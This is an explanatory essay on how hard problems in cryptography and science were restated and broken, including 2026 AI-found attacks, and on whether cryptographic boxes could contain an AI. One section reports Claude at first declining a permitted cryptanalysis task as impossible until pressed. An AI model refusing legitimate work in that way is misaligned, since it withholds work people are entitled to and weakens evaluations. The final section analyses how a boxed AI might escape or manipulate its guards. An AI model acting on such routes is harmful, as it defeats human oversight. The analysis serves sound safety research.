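NIST held a competition for cryptographic schemes designed to resist quantum computers, and in 2022 researchers broke two of the leading entries on ordinary computers.

One case was SIKE, a cryptographic scheme based on a protocol from 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* describes it as a pair of secret walks through a vast network whose nodes are elliptic curves and whose links are isogenies, maps that turn one curve into another. Alice and Bob start at the same curve, and each takes a walk and publishes the endpoint. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same curve, which serves as their shared key. To make the walks meet, they also have to publish where their walks send certain points on the starting curve.

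Costello's *The Case for SIKE* defended the scheme on its tenth anniversary and announced $55,000 in prizes for solving reduced versions. The first point in Costello's talk on the paper was "A decade unscathed". Fifteen months later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE's lowest-security version in about an hour.

"An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH" (2022) broke a key exchange scheme whose secret is a walk between elliptic curves. It used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997 about surfaces built from pairs of elliptic curves. Surfaces are more complicated than curves, but using them with the points that SIDH makes public lets an attacker check a guess about the next step of the walk. If a walk has 100 steps with three options each, there are $3^{100}$ possible routes, but an attacker who can check each step separately needs at most 300 guesses.

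Castryck and Decru report in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023) that the attack runs in polynomial time, apart from some one-off factoring and assuming certain heuristics hold. Longer keys therefore couldn't protect SIKE as they had protected RSA. The attack doesn't solve the general problem of finding a walk between two curves, because it needs the extra points. Steven Galbraith, quoted in Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*, said these points had "always been an annoyance and a potential weakness". The attack didn't affect the four algorithms NIST had just selected, which use different mathematics.

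The other entry was Rainbow, a digital signature scheme from 2005. To forge a signature, an attacker has to solve a system of quadratic equations. This is NP-hard in general, but the signer knows a hidden structure that makes Rainbow's equations easy to solve. Beullens noted in 2020 that cryptographers had published no new attacks on Rainbow since 2008.

Earlier accounts had described the hidden structure as a disguised arrangement of two kinds of variables, called oil and vinegar. *Improved Cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow* (Beullens, 2020) described it more simply, as a hidden subspace of inputs on which all the public equations give zero. Beullens then found attacks that reduced the estimated work by a factor of $2^{17}$ for one set of parameters and $2^{53}$ for another.

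Two years later, Beullens went further by studying how the outputs of Rainbow's equations change when the inputs shift. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, he recovered a secret key at the lowest security level in 53 hours on average. Rainbow had been one of NIST's three finalists for signatures, and NIST then dropped it. Few people were using it by then. SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* lists one experimental network tool and one cryptocurrency that used it.

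### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1969, Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain has far too many possible shapes for it to try them all. If each of 100 links could take only three positions, there would be $3^{100}$ shapes, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models that place the chain on a grid.

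Simulating the fold is also slow, because each step of a physical simulation covers about two millionths of a billionth of a second. A protein that folds in a millisecond therefore needs about 500 billion steps. Naam included some "important scenarios of protein folding" among his examples of exponentially difficult problems. Gwern quotes the passage and responds only by pointing to AlphaFold 2.

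AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape without following the folding process. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 experimentally determined structures. The program also compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two positions far apart on the chain tend to mutate together, they are probably close in the folded shape.

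DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 at a 2020 contest in which teams predicted protein structures that the organisers hadn't yet released. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable with experimental results. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of its researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The NP-hardness proofs still stand, but natural proteins are not worst cases, because evolution favours chains that fold reliably. AlphaFold 2 does not show how a protein gets to its final shape, and it does less well on proteins with few known relatives or no fixed shape. Naam may still be right about simulation, but biologists no longer had to wait for simulation to get the shapes.

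### Which cases were restatements

Most of the cryptographic cases both restate the problem and narrow it. Shamir restated the search for a key as integer programming, but he also relaxed the problem by accepting a method that works for most keys of a special form. Castryck and Decru restated only the special case of the walking problem that includes extra points. AlphaFold 2 relaxes structure prediction, because it gives approximate answers for natural proteins. It is a substitution for anyone who had assumed that the task was to simulate folding.

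| Case | Time before the solution | Type of reformulation | Problem that remained hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack cipher | 6 years | Restatement and relaxation | General knapsack problems |
| RSA-129 | 17 years | Restatement | Factoring much longer numbers |
| Factoring by periods | 17 years after RSA appeared | Restatement, for a new type of machine | Factoring on ordinary computers |
| SIKE | 11 years | Restatement of a special case | Finding a walk without the extra points |
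| Rainbow | 17 years | Restatement of a special case | General quadratic equations |
| Protein structure | About 50 years | Relaxation, or substitution for simulation | Simulating how proteins fold |

In several of these cases, the designers needed a special structure so that the rightful user could decrypt or sign, and the attackers exploited that structure. AES has no public key, so its designers didn't have to publish a disguised version of an easy problem. Thomas Prest, a cryptographer quoted by Quanta Magazine, said that an object may show no obvious structure from one perspective but an exploitable structure from another, and that "the hard part is to identify the right new perspective."

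### Problems that held

Factoring large numbers on ordinary computers has remained hard despite decades of work. The number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990, was still the fastest known method in 2025. In 2020, a team used it to factor a 250-digit number with about 2,700 years of processor time, while a 2,048-bit RSA key has 617 digits. Researchers have improved the method a great deal since 1990, but none of the improvements made its running time polynomial in the number of digits.

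AES has resisted attack even better. Cryptographers have analysed it since its publication in 1998, and the best-known attack on the full 128-bit version, from 2011, needs about $2^{126}$ operations, only four times fewer than the $2^{128}$ needed to try every key. Faster attacks exist on the versions with longer keys, but they require data encrypted under several keys related in a way the attacker chooses, which well-designed systems don't allow.

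Restating the problem of breaking AES has not solved it. In 2002, Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk showed that finding a 128-bit AES key is equivalent to solving 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknowns, and they proposed a method for solving such systems. The equations are correct, but later analysis showed that the method doesn't work as they had hoped. Rainbow was vulnerable because its quadratic equations had a hidden subspace, and nobody has found anything comparable in the AES equations.

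The 1978 McEliece cipher is another old design that has lasted. Its large keys kept it from catching on, according to Sophos' *post quantum cryptography new algorithm gone in 60 minutes*, but its modern version reached the fourth round of NIST's competition.

Some problems may have no faster solution. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, a mailing-list thread started by Doge Protocol (2023), cryptographers discussed whether AI could break ciphers. Bas Westerbaan admitted that the field had misjudged how hard problems were before because it didn't know certain tricks. But he said nothing guarantees that a much faster method exists, and where none does, even a future AI won't make a difference.

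### How often new ciphers fail

NIST's competition gives something close to a base rate, because NIST published its list of entries before anyone knew which would fail. Bernstein (2023) followed all 69 submissions from 2017 in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*. He counted a submission as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to attack than AES-128, and as unbroken if the difficulty of the attack was unclear.

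| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Selected by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Few of these were technicalities. For 20 of the 33, researchers had demonstrated the attack or found that it would take almost no computation. At the other extreme, one scheme fell an estimated seven bits short of the target.

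Oddly, the schemes NIST selected did worse than the whole group of survivors. Bernstein calculates that if NIST had picked 28 of the 48 at random, the chance of a result this bad would have been below 1%. He suggests that NIST may have favoured fast schemes, which may be less secure, or that its selections attracted more attacks. The calculation treats failures as independent, but four of the ten broken selections relied on closely related mathematics and fell to the same line of attack.

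These percentages include schemes broken because of design mistakes and small miscalculations as well as those broken by new mathematics, so the share broken by restating the problem must be lower. They may also understate how many schemes will eventually fail, since a scheme that was unbroken in 2023 could still be breakable. The count ends before AI systems produced their 2026 results on HAWK, a newer signature candidate, and on lattice problems.

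The rates also don't carry over directly to an older cipher. The submissions were mostly new designs, and 21 of the 33 failures came in the first round, within about a year. The competition that chose AES was similar. Bernstein cites an estimate that about a third of its 15 candidates were publicly broken within 12 months. AES survived that selection and more than two decades of further attacks, so a 48% chance of failure would be far too pessimistic for the encrypted archive.

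A problem's age alone is a poor guide to its difficulty, however. Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken, but for 12 of those years nobody had published a new attack on it. Beullens hoped that his simpler description would make the scheme easier for cryptanalysts to approach, which suggests that few had studied it closely. Anyone who cites a problem's age in a safety case should also report how many people have worked on it, and how recently.

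### Missing failures

A list of famous breaks can't show how often restatement works, because failed attempts rarely become famous. A researcher who spends months rewriting a cipher in different mathematical terms without breaking it usually has nothing to publish. The rewriting of AES as equations is an exception, because it looked like a threat at first. Decru's work on SIKE began with a failed attempt to extend its underlying protocol for use in another type of cryptography. Quanta Magazine's readers know about that failure only because it gave him the idea for the attack.

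The size of this effect is unknown, but it could be large. For example, if one serious restatement in a hundred succeeds and researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten, about 9% of published attempts will be successes. Anyone who judges from the literature will overestimate the success rate by a factor of about nine. These numbers are invented and could be far too high or too low.

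Secrecy biases the record the other way by hiding solutions. Designers at IBM and the US National Security Agency knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in the 1970s, but academics didn't publish it until around 1990. In the meantime, some ciphers looked stronger from the public record than they were.

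## Hard problems that AI systems restated in 2026

In 2026, AI systems restated several problems that specialists had thought were hard. The results weakened a proposed signature scheme, sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, cast doubt on the mathematics behind two new encryption standards, and refuted a famous hypothesis about logic puzzles. None of the four results lets anyone read a file or forge a signature in a system that people use.

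### A missed symmetry in HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a NIST standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Léo Ducas as one of HAWK's designers. After May 2026, HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine left in the competition, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site.

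A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and the secret key undoes the disguise. An attacker can recover the secret key by looking for unusually short steps between grid points, but the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A symmetry can reduce the number of dimensions an attacker has to work in. On graph paper, swapping the horizontal and vertical coordinates maps the grid onto itself, and the only points that don't move lie on one diagonal. Someone who knows about the symmetry can search that line instead of the whole plane. Van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK* (2025) that an extra symmetry of the right kind would let an attacker work in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. They knew of no such symmetry that an attacker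 could find, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found a way to restate a hard problem in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Several copies of the model read the literature, did the algebra and ran experiments. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

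| Version | Estimated work before | Estimated work after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small version published as a target | $2^{64}$ | $2^{38}$ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ | about $10^{32}$ times |

Anthropic's program takes an average of three hours and 42 minutes to recover a HAWK-256 key on a server with 96 processor cores. Anyone can check the result by signing a message with the recovered key. The attack is still impractical against the versions meant for real use. At a billion billion elementary operations a second, it would take about ten million years to break HAWK-512.

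HAWK-512 was supposed to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which NIST puts at about $2^{143}$ operations, but the attack brought it below that level. The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published it. They could have doubled the parameters, but HAWK would then have lost the efficiency that was its main attraction.

Anthropic described the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem that the attacker has to solve, but the exponents in the table fall by only 28% to 41%.

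In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green observed that the attack used well-known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It is therefore a restatement of the same kind as the attacks on SIKE and Rainbow. It also shows that the assurance "does not affect security" can be unreliable. A published paper had pointed to the opening 14 months earlier, and experts had neither closed it nor found a way to exploit it in two rounds of review.

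### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. The best attacks on seven rounds use a method called meet-in-the-middle.

Suppose a cipher encrypts each message twice, with two separate 20-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take $2^{40}$ steps. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can instead encrypt the message under every possible first key and store the results in a table. He then decrypts the encrypted form under every possible second key and looks for matches in the table. This takes about $2^{21}$ steps, plus memory for the table. A second message and its encrypted form let him rule out false matches.

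In the best earlier attack on seven-round AES, the attacker had to try 256 possible values at one stage and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it called the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for every value, so the attacker no longer needs to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings. According to Anthropic, the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before, depending on how one measures running time.

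The attack is still completely impractical because the attacker must persuade the key's owner to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, about $6 \times 10^{32}$ bytes, and then carry out about $2^{89}$ operations. The attack doesn't extend to the full ten rounds, so the estimate for AES-128 itself is unchanged.

The evidence for this result is also weaker than for HAWK, because nobody can run the attack at full size. Anthropic ran the complete attack only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, and extrapolated the resources the real attack would need from measurements of its parts. The model found the method in about a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Green called the attack a modest improvement on work from 2013 and wasn't sure how much of the speed-up would remain in practice.

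Mythos Preview did much better against LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ operations. The model's attack needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages, about a billion, and finishes within an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. On three other designs, including the hash function SHA-1, its improvement was less than a factor of ten.

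Green expects ciphers like AES to resist attack better than public-key schemes. Designers make these ciphers messy on purpose, whereas public-key schemes depend on a few neatly structured problems that too few people have studied. But LEA is messy like AES, so the amount of earlier study probably matters too. Nobody has broken LEA's full 24 rounds.

Anthropic chose which of these successes to report, so CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks taken mostly from four NIST competitions, gives a somewhat better idea of how often AI models succeed. According to the summary reprinted in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes with known practical attacks. The models may have recalled some of these attacks from their training data. Among schemes with no known practical attack, each model broke between 6 and 12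 at full strength.

### A model that called the task impossible

The AES attack nearly didn't happen, because Claude at first thought progress on AES was impossible and would not engage with the problem. It reported that its early runs had found nothing because there was "nothing easy to find" in "the most-studied block cipher in existence", and suggested changing the target.

The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are unsolvable and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its own instructions to tell its copies to look for new ideas, and made some progress on six rounds, but the researcher asked for seven. Over the next three days, he sent only three more substantive messages. When Claude went back to simple attacks, he told it to behave like a top researcher. When it proposed switching to a different cipher, he refused. In the last message, he encouraged it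 by writing, "we are not looking for low hanging fruit, we want proper research". Claude produced several hundred million tokens, or fragments of words, before it came up with the Möbius Bridge.

None of these messages contained any cryptography. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded that the model could not improve on the best attack, and an inability argument could have cited that result. Within days, the same model improved on that attack. It had given up at first for a respectable reason, which was that many capable people had tried and failed. Cryptographers trust AES for the same reason.

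This is a single case, and Anthropic reports no such refusal during the work on HAWK. Claude's claim that seven-round AES had no easy weaknesses was also correct. But a failed test supports an inability argument only if the model made a real attempt, and a model may not make one if it treats the task as impossible. If a model's response is that a task is too hard, evaluators should take that as a reason to press it further.

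### Structured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, all produced with unreleased Claude models. One of them is relevant to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for key exchange and digital signatures. ML-KEM is already widely used. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that support it.

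Both standards rely on a problem called learning with errors. A small example has two secret numbers, *x* and *y*, and uses arithmetic on a clock with 17 hours. If 2*x* + 7*y* = 7 and 4*x* + *y* = 0, school algebra gives *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. Adding a small random error to each right-hand side could give 2*x* + 7*y* ≈ 8 and 4*x* + *y* ≈ 16. Combining the equations enlarges the errors, and with hundreds of unknowns the errors hide the answer. Finding the secret then amounts to finding a nearby point in a lattice.

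In the unstructured version of the problem, all the coefficients on the left are random. This makes keys large, so the standards use patterned tables of coefficients. Each table consists of square blocks in which every row is a shifted copy of the row above, with some signs changed, so one row determines the whole block. The degree, *n*, is the number of entries in a row of a block, and the rank, *k*, is the number of blocks along each side of ML-KEM's table. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a public key of 800 bytes, while FrodoKEM, an unstructured design, needs 9,616.

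The best practical attacks ignore this pattern, and cryptographers estimated the security of the standards as if it weren't there. Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, gives the running time in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as

$$n^{\,\text{poly}(k)\,\log n}$$

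where poly(*k*) stands for some polynomial in the rank. If *k* stays fixed, this is quasi-polynomial growth, which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than exponential. The simplest formula of each kind shows the difference:

| *n* | $n^{\log_2 n}$ | $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{256}$ |
| 512 | $2^{81}$ | $2^{512}$ |
| 1,024 | $2^{100}$ | $2^{1,024}$ |
| 1,048,576 | $2^{400}$ | $2^{1,048,576}$ |

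The real attack has much larger constants, and CIRG calls its scale "galactic". CIRG estimated that it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The older attacks need vastly less computation, but they are also far from practical.

The new attack becomes competitive only as *n* grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which raises the rank *k*. The attack's exponent contains a polynomial in *k*. If that polynomial were $k^2$, for example, doubling the rank would quadruple the exponent, while the exponent of the older attacks would only about double. Raising the rank therefore makes the new attack less competitive. The designers fixed *n* for convenience, so that the same arithmetic routines would work at every level, not because they foresaw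 such an attack.

FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST was still standardising, does increase the degree from 512 to 1,024. Ryan considers even 1,024 much too small for the attack to matter.

Experts disagreed about how much had changed. Just before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still regard the structured problems as hard for quantum computers. He added that the huge constants made the attack impractical but "can be and very often are improved". He had wondered for years why NIST accepted the extra structure just to get smaller keys. Ryan advised users of the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change might introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

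These positions are compatible, because Aaronson was talking about the problem as *n* increases without limit and Ryan about the sizes in use. Anthropic and CIRG do disagree about what happens next. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic tested its method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will make real attacks easier. CIRG's view is safer, because tests of one method are weak evidence about its successors.

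### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The result with the widest theoretical reach has the least practical effect. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every method for solving 3-SAT puzzles with *n* variables needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. The constant could be small. By 2025, the best method with a guaranteed running time took about $1.31^n$ steps, which corresponds to *c* = 0.39. Under the hypothesis, better methods could lower this figure, but not to zero.

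In the methods that refuted it, the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*. OpenAI's method, from October 2026, even counts all the solutions to a puzzle. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, gives the running time that the proof checker Lean verified. Apart from a factor polynomial in the length of the puzzle, it is

$$2^{O\left(n (\log\log n)^2 / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

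The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. Exhaustive search takes $2^n$ steps, so the formula improves on it only when the fraction is below one. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to one, the fraction is above one for every *n* from 6 up to $2^{65536}$.

Szeider's threshold of $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses applies to the sharper version in the appendix of OpenAI's paper. The simpler version in the main text is an exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. On real puzzles, both versions are slower than the older methods. With 100 variables, exhaustive search takes about $10^{30}$ steps, while the older methods take about $1.31^{100}$, or $5 \times 10^{11}$.

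Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems, including the travelling salesman problem, require exponential time. Those arguments no longer hold because they depended on the hypothesis. The problems haven't become easier, but there is now less reason to believe that they require exponential time.

The refutation has also affected cryptography, at least in theory. CIRG mentions that it has led to attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These attacks are separate from Anthropic's quantum algorithm, and they show that a galactic algorithm for one problem can be used in an attack on another.

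### Results that point the other way

AI systems also produced evidence that some problems are hard. Anthropic's other three lattice papers strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. The company also reported finding no better quantum attacks on them, and no better attacks using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure.

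Researchers seldom publish failed searches by strong models, so this result helps fill a gap in the record. Its value depends on how thorough the search was, and the AES episode shows that a model can stop searching too early.

Other results are proofs of hardness. The permanent, the subject of VP ≠ VNP, differs from the determinant only in its signs. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Aaronson points out that the new proofs limit a whole family of restatements in the strict sense, those that rewrite a permanent as the determinant of a larger table. If the entries of the larger table are sums of constants and constant multiples of the original entries, its size must grow faster than any polynomial in *n* for an *n* × *n* permanent.

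A lower bound, like a galactic algorithm, may matter only for inputs larger than any used in practice. If the unknown constant in Anthropic's bound, $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$, is one, then the bound for a table with 1,000 rows is about 520,000 operations. The table has a million entries, so just reading it takes longer. Proofs that a problem is hard as *n* grows need to be checked against the input sizes in use, just as proofs that it is easy do.

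OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture concerns relaxation. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of several values, and each condition links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The proof shows that it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the conditions can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can.

Many optimisation problems share this difficulty. One is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Guaranteeing 88% is now known to be NP-hard, so accepting an approximate answer makes this problem much easier only if about 87.8% is enough. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that similar limits hold for a range of problems. These limits apply only to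 worst cases.

The AI proofs settle how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, grows with their size. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for two *n* by *n* matrices. In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen restated the calculation to use about $n^{2.81}$ steps, and decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Many experts thought it would eventually reach 2. OpenAI's model lowered the exponent to 9/4 in October and proved in November that it can go no lower. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says the second proof shocked him more, because he hadn't expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

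No restatement of matrix multiplication will beat that exponent. A similar guarantee about a cipher would strengthen a safety case that relies on it. But computers already multiply matrices easily, and the theorem only limits how much faster they can do it. Nobody has yet proved a bound anywhere near what security requires for the problems behind ciphers. Aaronson expects more lower bounds to follow, along with algorithms that break cryptography now in use.

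### Discoveries that remain unpublished

Some such discoveries may already exist. It was unclear at first whether the disclosures that US agencies announced on 2 December concerned Anthropic's lattice papers. A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said they did not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as calling the discovery new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's. It concerned other algorithms, which he declined to name. Britain had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

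Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, described three possibilities in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. Someone may have found a faster attack for ordinary computers, which would be fairly serious if it were efficient. Or they may have found a faster quantum attack, or a better way to correct errors in quantum computers, so that a smaller machine would be enough. He thought no public information made any of these more likely than the others.

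Matishak and Martin report that the US National Security Agency still suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change. That would be odd advice if the agency knew of a practical attack on such keys. The agency also left the lattice standards in place. NIST reaffirmed its confidence in those standards on 3 December, after assessing Anthropic's results, and has urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. People who have seen the secret findings apparently trust the new standards more than the systems they replace.

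People outside those governments and companies no longer have a full public record of the best known attacks, just as they didn't in the early days of differential cryptanalysis. A safety case that relies on a published security level should therefore say that the level reflects only published attacks. Some AI developers now know of attacks that the reviewers of their safety cases may not know about.

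### When an assumption falls but nothing breaks

A security estimate for a real cipher usually combines the amount of computation the best known attack needs at the size in use with a belief about why nobody will find a much better attack. The results of 2026 weakened these two parts to different degrees.

A safety case that cited the Exponential Time Hypothesis would now contain a false premise, but its conclusion could easily still be true. Its author could repair it by citing the amount of computation the best attack needs at the relevant size, which did not change when the hypothesis was refuted. For HAWK, the estimate of that computation was too high, by a factor of more than four trillion for HAWK-512. An AI system still could not forge a HAWK-512 signature in August 2026, but the margin was smaller.

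The lattice standards are the most difficult case, because the estimate of ML-KEM's security still stands even though the assumption behind it was wrong. Cryptographers had assumed that ML-KEM's structure gives an attacker no real help, but it does, at least when the attacker has a quantum computer and *n* is very large. The structure may still be useless to attackers at *n* = 256, but that is now a separate claim with less evidence behind it.

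A theoretical opening against a scheme sometimes leads to a break and sometimes doesn't. The symmetry paper on HAWK led to an attack after 14 months, and the first improved attacks on Rainbow came two years before the scheme was broken. But the equations that seemed to threaten AES in 2002 have not led to a break in more than 20 years. For most of that history, a few specialists did all the searching. If a model can find in 60 hours what reviewers missed in two years, failures and breakthroughs should both arrive sooner. Surviving a thorough search by a strong model then becomes more important evidence of a scheme's security, while its years of survival before 2026 count for less than they used to.

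The right response also depends on how long the claim has to hold. A company that will replace its AI agent within a year can reasonably assume that the agent will not break ML-KEM in that time, especially since the new attack needs a large quantum computer. But the personnel files may have to stay secret for decades. AES protects the archive itself, but suppose the company once sent the archive's key to another office under ML-KEM, and someone recorded the traffic. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that US officials say adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later. If somebody improves the attack in 2035, replacing ML-KEM then will not protect a key recorded in 2026.

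## Containment by cryptography or proof, and routes around it

Cryptography, which usually protects data from outsiders, could also isolate an AI from the outside world. Some researchers want to use mathematical proofs instead. If either approach worked, it would contain an AI however intelligent it was, because escaping would require solving an infeasible problem or doing something impossible.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

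Paul Christiano, a cryptographer who later worked on AI safety, made an early proposal in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). He imagines a programmer who has designed a self-improving and possibly dangerous AI called Hal, and who wants Hal to design a second AI that a computer can automatically certify as friendly to people. Even if nobody reads anything Hal writes, Hal has to run on a physical computer, which gives off heat and radio waves. Christiano thought it was hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those.

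His solution uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose Alice wants a helper to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. She adds a secret random digit to each, 5 to the first and 8 to the second, and keeps only the last digit of each sum. The helper receives 8 and 2, adds them, and returns the last digit, 0. Alice counts back 13 places (5 + 8) from 0 on a dial with ten digits and gets 7.

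This trick handles only addition. A fully homomorphic scheme also handles multiplication, and adding and multiplying encrypted zeros and ones is enough to run any program. In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to build such a scheme, assuming that a certain lattice problem is hard.

In Christiano's box, Hal's own code is part of the encrypted data:

1. The programmer encrypts Hal and runs it. The computer performs the same sequence of operations whatever Hal is thinking.
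2. Hal outputs a design, which is also encrypted, and the programmer destroys Hal.
3. A simple program called the arbiter tests the design without decrypting it. The programmer decrypts a single bit, which shows whether the design passed.
4. If it passed, the programmer runs the new AI in encrypted form and decrypts only its output.

The guarantee follows by contradiction. Suppose running Hal had some effect on the world that a feasible computation could detect. An observer could then tell an encrypted run of Hal from an encrypted run of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. An ordinary sandbox does not cover the heat and radio waves from the computer that runs Hal, but this guarantee does.

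The guarantee depends on the lattice problem being hard and on the secret key staying secret. The computer that handles the key can leak it through its emissions, so Christiano suggested using a quantum computer for that step, or even destroying the key. For the whole plan to be safe, the arbiter must also never approve a dangerous design.

### Would the encryption hold?

One commenter objected that all cryptographic schemes so far had "been broken, or we expect them to be broken eventually". Christiano replied that most people strongly suspect some schemes can't be broken, because the problems behind them really are hard. He said that most failures in practice come from the system around the cryptography, and that this system would be very simple in his box. He admitted that his proof or his assumptions about physics and computation could be wrong, but he saw "no opportunity for an AI to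 outthink me if I am right".

The history of cryptanalysis gives both some support, since about half of NIST's 2017 submissions were broken while AES and factoring held up. But "if I am right" includes a hardness assumption that nobody can prove. As another commenter pointed out, secure homomorphic encryption can exist only if P ≠ NP, so nobody should be more confident that it exists than that P ≠ NP. Gentry's scheme also relied on structured lattices, which Anthropic's quantum algorithm has since made less trustworthy in theory.

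Commenters also found ways for the plan to fail with the encryption intact:

- **The arbiter.** Hal could design a dangerous AI that passes the test. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point, but hoped that checking a proof of friendliness would be much easier than finding one. Another commenter thought that anyone able to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence would almost certainly be able to build a friendly one directly.
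- **The key holder.** Someone might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano accepted this too, and hoped that cryptographers could devise a key that opens only approved outputs.
- **The guards' conscience.** People who know what Hal is capable of might fear that it is simulating human-like minds, which would die if they switched it off. Hal could influence them in this way without sending a message. Christiano answered that this danger exists before anyone builds a box.

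The box would also be very slow. Christiano's optimistic estimate in 2010 was a slowdown of a couple of billion times with the methods of the day. *FHE Can't Save Us*, an essay first posted in 2024, puts the slowdown at between a thousand and a million times. At a million, a 100-day training run would take about 270,000 years. The essay's own example exceeds that range, because an encrypted multiplication takes nine seconds instead of nanoseconds, which is billions of times slower. In *SoK*, a 2025 survey of the field, Xue, Xin and colleagues still considered it unclear whether existing methods could support the full range of AI computation.

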